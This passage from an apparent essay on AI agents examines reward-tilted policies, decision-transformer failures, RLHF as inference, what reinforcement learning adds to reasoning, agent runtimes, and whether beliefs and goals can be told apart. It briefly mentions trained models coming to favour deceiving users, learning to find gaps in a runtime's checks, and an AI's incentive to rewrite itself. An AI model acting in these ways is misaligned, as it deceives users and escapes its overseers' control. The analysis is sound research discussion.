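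where Z is the sum of p(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(a) = β × log [π*(a) / p(a)] + β × log Z

When we substitute this into J, the terms containing p cancel and leave

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The policy doesn't affect Z, so J is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π = π*. The best policy is therefore p reweighted towards actions with high reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of events, and notes that the argument is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, the method active predictors use to fit their beliefs.

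If the reward is the logarithm of the probability of success and β is 1, then exp(r(a)/β) is the probability of success, and π* is the policy we get by conditioning on success. With β = 0.1, the formula raises that probability to the tenth power, which is like conditioning on the action succeeding ten times in a row.

| β | Probability of choosing B | Rate of success |
|---|---|---|
| no reward term | 10 percent | 54 percent |
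| 1 | 17 percent | 57 percent |
| 0.25 | 54 percent | 72 percent |
| 0.1 | 98 percent | 89 percent |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so the agent moves from A to B because of the strength of its goal. B is 1.8 times as likely to succeed as A, and 1.8 to the tenth power is about 357, which easily outweighs a nine-to-one habit of choosing A.

Long plans need an even stronger goal. Suppose a robot has four possible moves at each step, and its model assigns them equal probability. One possible first move is to press a nearby button, which opens a door one time in ten. A particular series of ten moves always opens the door. The model assigns that series a probability of about one in a million, so assuming success favors the button by about 26,000 to 1. The series becomes more likely than the button only when β falls below about 0.18, and a series of thirty moves would need a β below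 0.06. An action with zero probability under p has zero probability at any β.

A reader of *On Goal-Models* pointed out another weakness of decision transformers: their actions depend on how they expect the agent to choose later. Suppose past agents used two doors equally often. The right-hand door led to success half the time. The left-hand door opened onto a fork where one path always led to success and the other never did, but only a tenth of the agents who got there took the successful path. A model that assumes success goes left with a probability of only one in six. If it did go left, it would assume success again at the fork and take the correct path every time. Its forecast of a one-in-ten chance of success through the left-hand door is therefore far too low for the model itself, although it is accurate for past agents.

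### Mistaking luck for skill

Setting a higher goal doesn't help when good results come from luck. Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 10 or a lottery ticket that has a 1 percent chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing, which makes the ticket worth 1 on average. If the designer asks for a payoff of 100, the model will always choose the ticket, because nobody who took the sure payoff ever received 100. Asking for 10 would produce the right choice, but the designer would need to know in advance that 10 is the best average available.

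The tilted formula avoids this mistake only because r(a) is an expected reward. With β = 10 and a p that gives the two options equal probability, the agent takes the sure payoff 71 percent of the time. If the designer instead tilts whole sequences of events by the payoff each one actually brought, a winning ticket gets a weight of exp(10), or about 22,000, and the agent buys the ticket 99 percent of the time. Tilting the sequences raises the probability of winning as well as the probability of buying, even though the agent controls only whether it buys.

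Paster and colleagues found this failure in a small gambling game with three actions. One action always paid 1, and the other two were gambles that lost on average. In the recorded data, one of the gambles also paid 1 about half the time, so an agent asked for a payoff of 1 chose that gamble a third of the time and averaged −0.17. More data would not have helped, since the recorded proportions were already correct. Paster and colleagues argue that earlier tests missed the problem because in most of them the same actions nearly always produced the same result.

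They also proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the agent can reliably reach a goal if and only if learning that somebody reached it would not change the forecast of how the world responds to each action. A payoff of 100 fails this test because learning that the holder received 100 raises the ticket's chance of winning from 1 percent to certainty.

Their remedy, ESPER, conditions on an average payoff instead of an actual one. One neural network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Another predicts how the environment will respond, using the group labels, and the training penalises the first network whenever the labels improve those predictions. "Bought a ticket" would therefore be a better label than "won the lottery", which reveals the result of the draw. ESPER then works out the average payoff in each group and trains a policy to predict actions from those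 averages. In the lottery example the averages are 1 and 10, so a policy asked for 10 chooses the sure payoff.

The researchers tested ESPER on the gambling game and two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to block the rightmost column a fifth of the time. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the agent scored 1 if it made a tile of 128. The researchers compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score was 1 in all three games.

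| Game | Conditioning on payoff | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the decision transformer's best score in Connect Four as only 0.2, but either figure is well below ESPER's. In 2048, using all 5 million recorded steps instead of a twentieth of them did not improve the decision transformer's results, while ESPER's came closer to the requested payoff. ESPER has to learn a decent model of the environment first, and its training can be sensitive to the settings. It also uses the average payoff of a group to estimate how good a way of acting is, a kind of estimate the original method had done without.

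### Mistaking an action for evidence

A predictive model can also go wrong when it acts in place of an expert who knew more than it does. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert was told. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

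When the model has to choose without information about the prize's location, it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it adds this choice to the history as though the expert had made it, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1 and that it will succeed. The true probability is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the location had caused it, but the model's choice was random.

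Ortega and colleagues repair the error by treating the agent's own actions as interventions. An intervention, written do(a), sets an action from outside and cuts its connection to whatever would normally have caused it. So

P(prize in box 1 given do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

The agent can still learn from what it finds in the box, because the contents are an observation.

A longer example shows how much the difference matters. The best of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best, so at first it gives each a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3.

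| Result on machine 3 | Probability that 3 is best, if the play counts as the expert's | Probability that 3 is best, if the play counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The model that treats its own play on machine 3 as the expert's assigns a higher probability to machine 3 being the best, even after losing on it. In three sample runs of twenty plays each, this model settled on the best machine once and mostly stuck to a wrong one in the other two. The model that treats its plays as interventions tried more machines early on. Over the last five plays of each of its three runs, it chose the best machine 14 times out of 15.

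According to Ortega and colleagues, conditioning on a goal fails for the same reason. The designer chose to ask for a payoff of 100, but the model treats the payoff as an observation and infers that hidden facts, such as the winning lottery number, must be favourable.

The repair requires knowing which events caused which, and recordings alone may not show this. One solution is for the expert to watch the model during training and say what they would have done at each step. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, while the model's own action goes into the history. This is impossible when only recordings of the expert remain. If the model opens box 1 and the expert in the recording opened box 2, the recording no longer shows what happens next. Another recording that starts with box 1 may come from a day when the prize was somewhere else. However,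 the error disappears if the model can see everything the expert based the choice on.

Language models are vulnerable to this problem because they continue text that includes their own earlier sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that only tacos are available, and then offers cheeseburgers again. A person who writes about a menu has usually seen it, so their statement is good evidence of what is on it, but a statement the model made up is no evidence. If developers later train the model on its own text, they may reinforce the mistake.

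### Fine-tuning as inference

A base model can act, in a sense, by conditioning. Someone who wants working code can give it the opening of a document that a good programmer would have finished well, and have it predict the rest. Most developers go further and train the model to pursue an objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

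This objective is J with p as the base model and whole answers in place of actions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats the base model as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the ideal trained model as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single answer with the highest reward, so a model asked for a poem would write the same one every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

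A rule against swearing is a simple case. The posterior removes every text that contains a swear word and leaves the rest in their original proportions. The developers could get the same result without training by discarding answers with swear words and sampling again. Korbak and colleagues consider this the main advantage of their view because it separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Developers can then ask whether they chose the wrong target or approximated the right one badly.

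They also argue that staying close to the base model matters more than maximising reward. Maximising reward without the penalty for departing from that model makes text repetitive, while some methods that minimise a divergence without any reinforcement learning work about as well as the standard one. These results are a good reason to keep the base model's variety, but they don't show that the trained model is still a pure predictor. Evidence is ordinarily something that happened, whereas the reward here is a score that developers chose. Developers could reverse that score without learning anything new about the world, and the "posterior" would reverse too, so the reward is a goal by the test of direction of fit.

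Real training may also not follow the formula closely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one produces an update that treats the reward as almost certain. It adds that in practice, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues note that their account had yet to explain why the average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The tilted formula would predict this if the rewards for the base model's answers followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting would then raise the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain would be σ times the square root of twice the divergence.

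### What reinforcement learning adds

Tilting can't help with an answer that has zero probability under p, so the formula suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more likely to do things it could already do. Researchers have tested this on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

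Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but fell behind when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions and found sound reasoning for 24 of them.

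The tilted formula explains why the model does better with a single attempt at each problem, but not why it solves fewer problems when given many attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal posterior π* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem, so it would never solve fewer problems. The narrowing must come from differences between real training and this ideal. For example, many training methods leave out the KL penalty, and changing a network to do better on some problems can make it worse at others.

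Studies from 2026 mostly agree that few of the gains are on problems the starting model could not solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with their starting models, which could already reason at length. Where the starting model often ran out of space before answering, the change came mainly from finishing in time. Where it had enough space, the trained model was right more often. On every test, the share of problems that only the trained model could solve exceeded the share that only the starting model could solve by at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang worked alone and allowed each model only eight attempts, so this study is weaker evidence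 about rare successes than the results of Yue and colleagues.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the change more precisely. On 120 problems from an American mathematics competition, training raised a small model's score from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the base model write the answers, but replaced its next word or word fragment with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the text and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 percent of the gain.

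They also tried making the base model's most probable answers even more probable, without using a reward. This helped a little on easier problems but not on the competition. We would expect this from the earlier example, since exaggerating the habits of an agent that already favours A nine to one would make it almost certain to choose A. The habits contain no information about which action works better, so that information has to come from the reward.

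Others think that reinforcement learning can build new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can improve the separate steps of a solution until the model can combine them into reasoning that the base model lacked. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested when such combinations appear by teaching three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models learned each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that required both, even with 64 attempts per problem.

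Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models. The third improved to 48 percent, and according to its records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began. After seeing 100 worked combinations, all three models solved some of the test problems, and reinforcement learning produced large gains in each. One went from 6 to 45 percent on a single attempt, and from 18 to 48 percent with 64 attempts. Training can therefore widen what a model solves in practice, provided that the model already succeeds occasionally. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar emerging view, that training sharpens what a model can already do but may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

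These experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial systems, on problems with a single checkable answer, so they may be weak evidence about long training on open-ended tasks. They also leave open whether a trained model has goals. An agent that goes from choosing B 10 percent of the time to 98 percent has gained no new action, but it makes different decisions. If B is deceiving the user, that change matters even though the base model could already do it. Knowing the reward is also not enough to identify what the trained model pursues, since different goals can earn the same reward in training.

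### Predictors with controls attached

Most AI agents built on language models rely on ordinary software to turn text into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026) calls this arrangement "Cartesian agency", after Descartes's division between mind and body. The language model is the predictive core. A program called the runtime gives it a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools, and notes on what has happened so far. The model writes a plan and a command, such as a web search. The runtime checks the command, carries it out, and adds the result to the next prompt. It also controls what the model may do, what to keep in memory, and when to retry or stop.

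Simple organisms steered by feedback long before brains could make detailed predictions, and prediction evolved because it improved control. A language model, by contrast, starts with prediction, and engineers add control afterwards. The paper argues that this works as well as it does because human writing already records the results of control. Instructions, code and accounts of corrected mistakes contain solutions that an agent would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

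Because the model is separate from the runtime, developers can record every command, restrict the tools, and test risky code in isolation. But all information about the agent's situation has to reach the model as text, and small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of a command can change what the agent does. A badly designed runtime may also hide abilities that appear suddenly when somebody improves it, and small errors build up over long tasks.

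The paper sets out three directions that designers could take.

| Design | Where control lies | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service, such as the Scientist AI | with people and strict external rules | helps with planning and checking without acting independently | can steer people through bad or persuasive advice; people may rely on it too much |
| Cartesian agent | shared between the model and the runtime | quick to build, with parts that developers can inspect and replace | sensitive to small changes in the runtime; errors accumulate |
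| Integrated agent | mostly inside the trained system | may cope better with surprises and learn from the results of its actions | harder to train, limit and audit |

A bounded service leaves the final decision with a person only if that person keeps judging its advice. Someone who approves every recommendation has in practice handed over the decision. An integrated agent may be better at stopping or asking for help at the right time, because it has learned from the consequences of its own actions, but outsiders have fewer chances to see or block what it is about to do.

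How developers train a model does not determine where control lies. A model trained entirely by reinforcement learning is still part of a Cartesian agent if an outside program decides when it stops and which tools it may use. But the paper predicts that control will shift from the outside program to the model. As developers reward agents for completing long tasks with tools, the models learn which tool to use, when to give up and how to recover from an error. A runtime can still refuse a command, but the model increasingly determines which commands the runtime receives. A model rewarded for results may also learn to find gaps in the runtime's checks.

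## Whether beliefs and goals can be told apart

When control moves from an outside program into a trained network, engineers can no longer point to the line of code that holds the goal. They may have to infer what the system believes and wants from its behavior, as people do with each other. The claim that goals settle decisions and predictions only inform them assumes that the system's beliefs and goals are separate.

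### Savage's separation

The von Neumann–Morgenstern method finds an agent's utilities from choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that choices can reveal the probabilities as well. Buchak illustrates Savage's theory with a cook making an omelette who doesn't know whether her sixth egg is rotten. The possible conditions of the egg are states, the meals that might result are outcomes, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for example, gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten.

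An observer can work out the cook's probabilities first. He offers her a choice between a prize if the egg is good and the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she bets on the egg, she thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to be good. He can narrow this down by replacing the coin with other chance events, such as at least one head in two tosses. Once he knows her probabilities, he can treat her acts as lotteries and find her utilities by the older method. If her choices satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits those choices.

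We can infer someone's beliefs from her choices between bets only if the prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. Suppose Clara prefers a bet that wins her an ice cream if tomorrow is sunny to one that wins her an ice cream if it rains. She may think sun is more likely, or she may enjoy ice cream more in the sun, and her choice alone doesn't show which.

| | Chance of sun | Worth of ice cream in sun | Worth in rain | Value of "ice cream if sunny" | Value of "ice cream if it rains" |
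|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara enjoys it more in the sun | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Clara expects sun | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both descriptions give every bet the same value. In general, an observer can multiply a state's probability by any positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number without changing their products. (If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, the observer can rescale them all.) Savage's axioms don't rule this out, because Clara prefers an ice cream to nothing in both kinds of weather. His theorem would give her a probability of 0.75 for sun even if she thought the probability was 0.5.

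Savage's answer was to describe outcomes fully enough to include everything the agent cares about, so "ice cream in the sun" and "ice cream in the rain" would be different outcomes. But his theory also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible rule that assigns outcomes to states. One such rule gives Clara ice cream in the sun on a day when it rains, and it is hard to say what choosing it would mean.

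Traders use the same freedom deliberately. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a slump. These investors will pay the same prices as people who value all dollars equally but think a slump has probability 2/3. Traders calculate with this second set of probabilities, called the risk-neutral measure, without believing that slumps happen two-thirds of the time.

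In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi suggests thinking of a probability as the betting odds at which one would be indifferent between the two sides. Those odds are often enough for choosing an action. But Clara would bet on the sun at odds of 3 to 1 under either description, so we can't tell from her odds what she expects.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

Richard Jeffrey objected to Savage's division of the world into states, acts and outcomes. In his 1965 theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, an agent assigns a probability P and a desirability V to every event, including its own acts. The desirability of an event is the utility the agent would expect if it learned that the event was true. An act's desirability is its expected utility, calculated from the probability of each state given the act.

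Bolker's theorem leaves more freedom in the choice of probabilities than Savage's does. Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* explains why, using an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Let Q(E) = P(E) × V(E), where P is an event's probability and V is its desirability. If two events can't both happen, the event that one or the other happens has a P equal to the sum of their Ps and a Q equal to the sum of their Qs. We can therefore draw each event as an arrow on a graph, with P along one axis and Q along the other. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the event's desirability. The agent's preferences depend only on the order of the slopes, so we can redraw the axes, which changes the probabilities, as long as that order stays the same.

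The new quantities are

P′ = dP + cQ and Q′ = bP + aQ

which make the new desirability

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

There are three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, or the order of preference would reverse. Second, cV + d must be positive for every event, so that no possible event gets a zero or negative probability. Third, cV + d must equal 1 for the event that is certain to happen, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. To see that the order survives, take any two events E and F:

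V′(E) − V′(F) = (ad − bc) × [V(E) − V(F)] / ([cV(E) + d] × [cV(F) + d])

Everything on the right except V(E) − V(F) is positive, so both differences have the same sign.

For example, take two equally likely states with desirabilities of 1 and −1, and set a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. Then P′ = P + Q/2 and Q′ = Q.

| State | P | V | Q | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
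| Bad | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |

All three conditions hold: ad − bc is 1, cV + d is never below 1/2, and the certain event, whose desirability is 0, keeps its probability of 1. Under both descriptions, the agent prefers the good state to not knowing which state will occur, and prefers not knowing to the bad state. In the second description, the agent is more optimistic but also more upset by a bad result, and the two changes cancel out.

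Two states give an agent very little to rank. Demski has a richer example, in which a traveller must take a left or a right path and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller gives each combination of world and path a probability of 0.25. The same transformation gives these figures:

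| World and path | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

Going left has a desirability of 0.25 before the change and 0.22 after it, while going right has −0.25 before and −0.29 after, so the traveller goes left in both cases. But his choice gives no information about the world in the original description. After the change, Left World has a probability of 0.67 if he goes left and only 0.29 if he goes right, as if his choice were evidence about geography.

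This looks like a good reason to reject the new description, and Savage's theory excludes it by requiring that the probability of a state not depend on the act. Demski thinks such axioms are "cheating" because they rule the transformation out by assumption. That seems too harsh when the agent knows that its choice can't affect the world or reveal anything about it, but an observer can't tell from the agent's preferences alone that it knows this.

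The transformation multiplies an event's probability by cV + d, so an event that is neither better nor worse than the average keeps its probability. If Clara doesn't care how a coin lands, no transformation can change her probability of 0.5 for heads. If an agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0, because any other value would make some probability negative. The agent's probabilities are then unique.

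Demski concludes that an agent can assign expected values to events without having a utility function from which those values are derived. He finds this closer to how people think, since comparing two events is easier than comparing two complete descriptions of the world. This approach might also help when agents with different beliefs form a coalition. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that such agents can't simply average their beliefs and their utilities separately, because the weight on each member's utility has to change as evidence favours one member's beliefs over another's. Demski expects adding the agents' arrows together to handle this, but he had not worked out the details.

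One reader objected that if we start only with preferences, "probability" is just a label for P. Another preferred to derive probabilities from rules for consistent belief, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes did, and introduce utility afterwards. Both objections are compatible with the mathematics. An observer who knows only an agent's preferences over events can't recover its probabilities, but the agent may still have them.

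### Weights on worlds that did not happen

Some researchers in agent foundations go further and doubt that an agent's most basic probabilities are beliefs. One reason is a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A very accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

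Suppose the agent has 100 dollars, the predictor is always right, and the coin lands heads. An agent that updates its beliefs now gives tails a probability of zero, so it refuses to pay, because paying would leave it with nothing instead of 100 dollars. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth an average of 5,050 dollars, since it leaves the agent with nothing after heads and 10,100 dollars after tails. A policy of refusing leaves it with 100 dollars either way.

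Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed an approach that pays, which became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version. Before receiving any input, the agent scores every policy f by

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and from then on does whatever that policy gives for the input it receives. It never revises its probabilities. New information still affects what it does, because the policy can give different actions for different inputs.

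An agent that updates would agree to pay if someone asked it before the toss. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that such an AI therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky. The updateless agent has no such incentive, but it gives away 100 dollars when it knows it will get nothing back. Dai's theory also needs a way to estimate what would happen if the agent's program produced one output instead of another, and he left that as an open problem.

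An updateless agent that has seen heads still gives tails a weight of one half. This is hard to call a belief, because the agent knows that the coin did not land tails. Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four meanings for the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
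- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai sees the same difficulty in all four meanings of the weights. The weights should represent complete ignorance, because the agent has them before it observes anything, but any choice of weights contains information. AIXI, for example, gives more weight to shorter programs, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. Dai leans towards the last meaning because arbitrary weights are easiest to accept under it. People expect beliefs to have reasons, but they allow each other to care about different things.

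A reader objected that this would justify wishful thinking, because if nothing makes one set of weights correct, people could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The answer was that most people don't care only about those worlds, and that changing the weights to feel better would be like changing one's utility function to give every outcome infinite utility. Even if someone convinced us that every possible world exists, we probably wouldn't spend all our money on lottery tickets.

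This explains why an agent shouldn't change the weights it has, but not why weights that favour simple worlds have made such good predictions. The same reader said he had trusted them because they work. The reply was that an algorithm that cares more about simple worlds might feel this way from the inside. That may be true, but the same reply could be used to defend any weights that happened to succeed. Dai's reading is most persuasive for the weights an agent starts with, and much less so for a forecast of rain based on thousands of similar days, on which agents with very different starting weights would usually come to agree.

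### Goals and planning methods

Savage's and Bolker's theorems assume an agent with consistent preferences. People make mistakes, so an observer also has to work out how they turn goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that behaviour doesn't determine a unique combination of goal and planning method.

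A man who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. To state this generally, let m be a planning method that turns a goal R into a policy m(R). Define an opposite method m* that treats every goal as its negative, so that m*(R) = m(−R). Then

m*(−R) = m(R)

and the two pairs produce exactly the same behaviour in every situation. More observations won't help. In AIXI's case, a machine that minimised the negative of total reward would do everything AIXI does.

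Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, but Mindermann and Armstrong found that a reasonable preference for simplicity isn't enough to separate a person's goals from her biases. Reversing both her goals and the way she pursues them predicts the same behavior and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Any program that describes her goals and biases can also compute what she will do, so a few extra lines can turn it into a description of someone who wants to do exactly that and never makes a mistake. This false description can't be much longer than the true one, and it may be shorter.

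*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a related essay, explains why this matters more for goals than for physics. If two theories of gravity always make the same predictions, an engineer can use either. But a chess coach who believes the man wants to lose will give him very different advice from one who believes he wants to win. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the effect of choosing the wrong pair as regret, the amount by which a result falls short of the best achievable one, and find that it can be high.

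### Goals and observers

In August 2025, Rajcic and Søgaard argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has goals. They criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and his co-workers, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze fits the definition. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random.

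Their more serious objection is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could test this by replacing the cheese with other food, but there would always be finer distinctions to test. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be making a similar judgment about it. A model that leaves out these judgments is manageable but may misdescribe both mice.

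Looking inside a system may not help identify its goal. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may have no representation of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned, but these classifiers did no better than chance.

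The classifiers' failure is weak evidence about goals. Sorting data points into classes differs from choosing actions for their results, and networks that compute the same thing can store it in very different numbers. Testing a network on some examples would show which task it had learned, so the network contained that information even though the classifiers couldn't detect it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the failure might be due to the classifiers, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

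*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) also treats agency as a choice of model. A slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain, can find the shortest route through a maze to food, and if researchers cut that route, it finds the next best. A control theorist describes this as feedback, a developmental biologist describes it as goal-directed behaviour, and many cognitive scientists would deny that the mould is an agent. Hallgren adds that these descriptions lead to different predictions and each does well in some settings. So the choice depends on the observer's purpose, but it is not arbitrary, because an experiment can show that a description fails for that purpose.

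### Evidence beyond choices

All these results limit what an observer can learn from behaviour or preferences, but engineers often know more. If they wrote the goal and the predictor as separate parts, they can see whether the program maximises or minimises, which removes the ambiguity of the two minus signs. They can also change the goal without changing the predictor.

Changing the goal can remove the Jeffrey–Bolker ambiguity too. Suppose an agent first cares only about rain and then only about an unrelated coin toss, while its beliefs stay the same. Under each goal, the transformation can distort the probability of the event the agent cares about but not of the other. Only the undistorted probabilities fit the agent's choices under both goals. Clara's case is harder, because every prize might be worth three times as much to her when it's sunny. The observer would need to know of at least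 one prize whose worth to her doesn't depend on the weather.

Access to a trained network reveals much less, because nobody has labelled its parts. Researchers would first have to find something inside it that they could change to alter its goal without altering its forecasts. If they did, the separation between goal and forecasts would be a fact about the network that observers with different purposes could check, though those observers might still disagree about how specific the goal was.

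Scoring forecasts against events provides another kind of evidence. In the two-state example, it could show that 0.5 was a better forecast than 0.75, but not that a desirability of 1 was more accurate than one of 2/3. However, a better score does not show that the agent holds that forecast, because the agent's own forecast may be wrong.

Asking the agent for its forecast doesn't fully solve the problem, because an answer is also an action. Suppose Clara earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual weather, and that points, like ice cream, are worth three times as much to her in the sun. If she believes that the chance of sun is 0.5, her best answer is

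(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

So the score reveals her true belief only if points are worth the same to her whatever the weather. Dai gives a case where this holds. An updateless agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white, and receives a logarithmic score. If it gives equal weight to every order of drawing, its best policy after one red ball is to assign a 4/9 chance to the next being red, as if it had updated. If it cared more about orders with many red balls at the start, it would assign a higher chance.

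Unlike Clara, a base model doesn't need to want points in order for its outputs to move towards the true frequencies, because its training program applies the score and weights every error in the same way. The results therefore don't apply to scored forecasts produced by this kind of training, but such forecasts show only that the system can predict. A system might give a probability of 0.5 when asked and still act as though it were 0.75.

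Simplicity alone helps least in telling beliefs from goals. It may favour the description of Demski's traveller in which his path is not evidence about geography, but it can't rule out a description that puts a minus sign on both an agent's goals and the way it pursues them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need "normative" assumptions, which they can't get from observation alone. For example, a chess coach who assumes that his pupil usually tries to win can learn a great deal from the pupil's games, including which mistakes he tends to make, but no number of games would confirm that assumption.

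## Whether an agent can predict its own choice

A chess coach can use his pupil's past games to forecast how the pupil will play next, and so can the pupil. If acting were a form of predicting, an agent could decide what to do by forecasting its own action and then carrying it out. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent shouldn't make this forecast while it is still deciding, a view Levi summarized by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

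In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. In the weak version, an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any option she is choosing among. In the strong version, she gives these options no probabilities at all. Under both versions, she can still predict what she will choose next week, and other people can predict what she will choose today.

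The strong thesis fits expected utility theory well. The formula for the expected utility of an action A contains the probability of each outcome if the agent takes A, but not the probability that she takes A. Spohn concluded in 1977 that models of decisions should leave out the probabilities of the agent's own actions, as AIXI's formula does. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, allows that an agent could assign them without contradicting herself, but considers them useless for deciding.

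### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi also argue from a standard way of measuring belief. If a bet costs C and pays S when some event happens, its betting rate is C/S. The highest rate at which someone would buy the bet is her probability for the event. For example, someone who would pay up to 45 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains gives rain a probability of 0.45.

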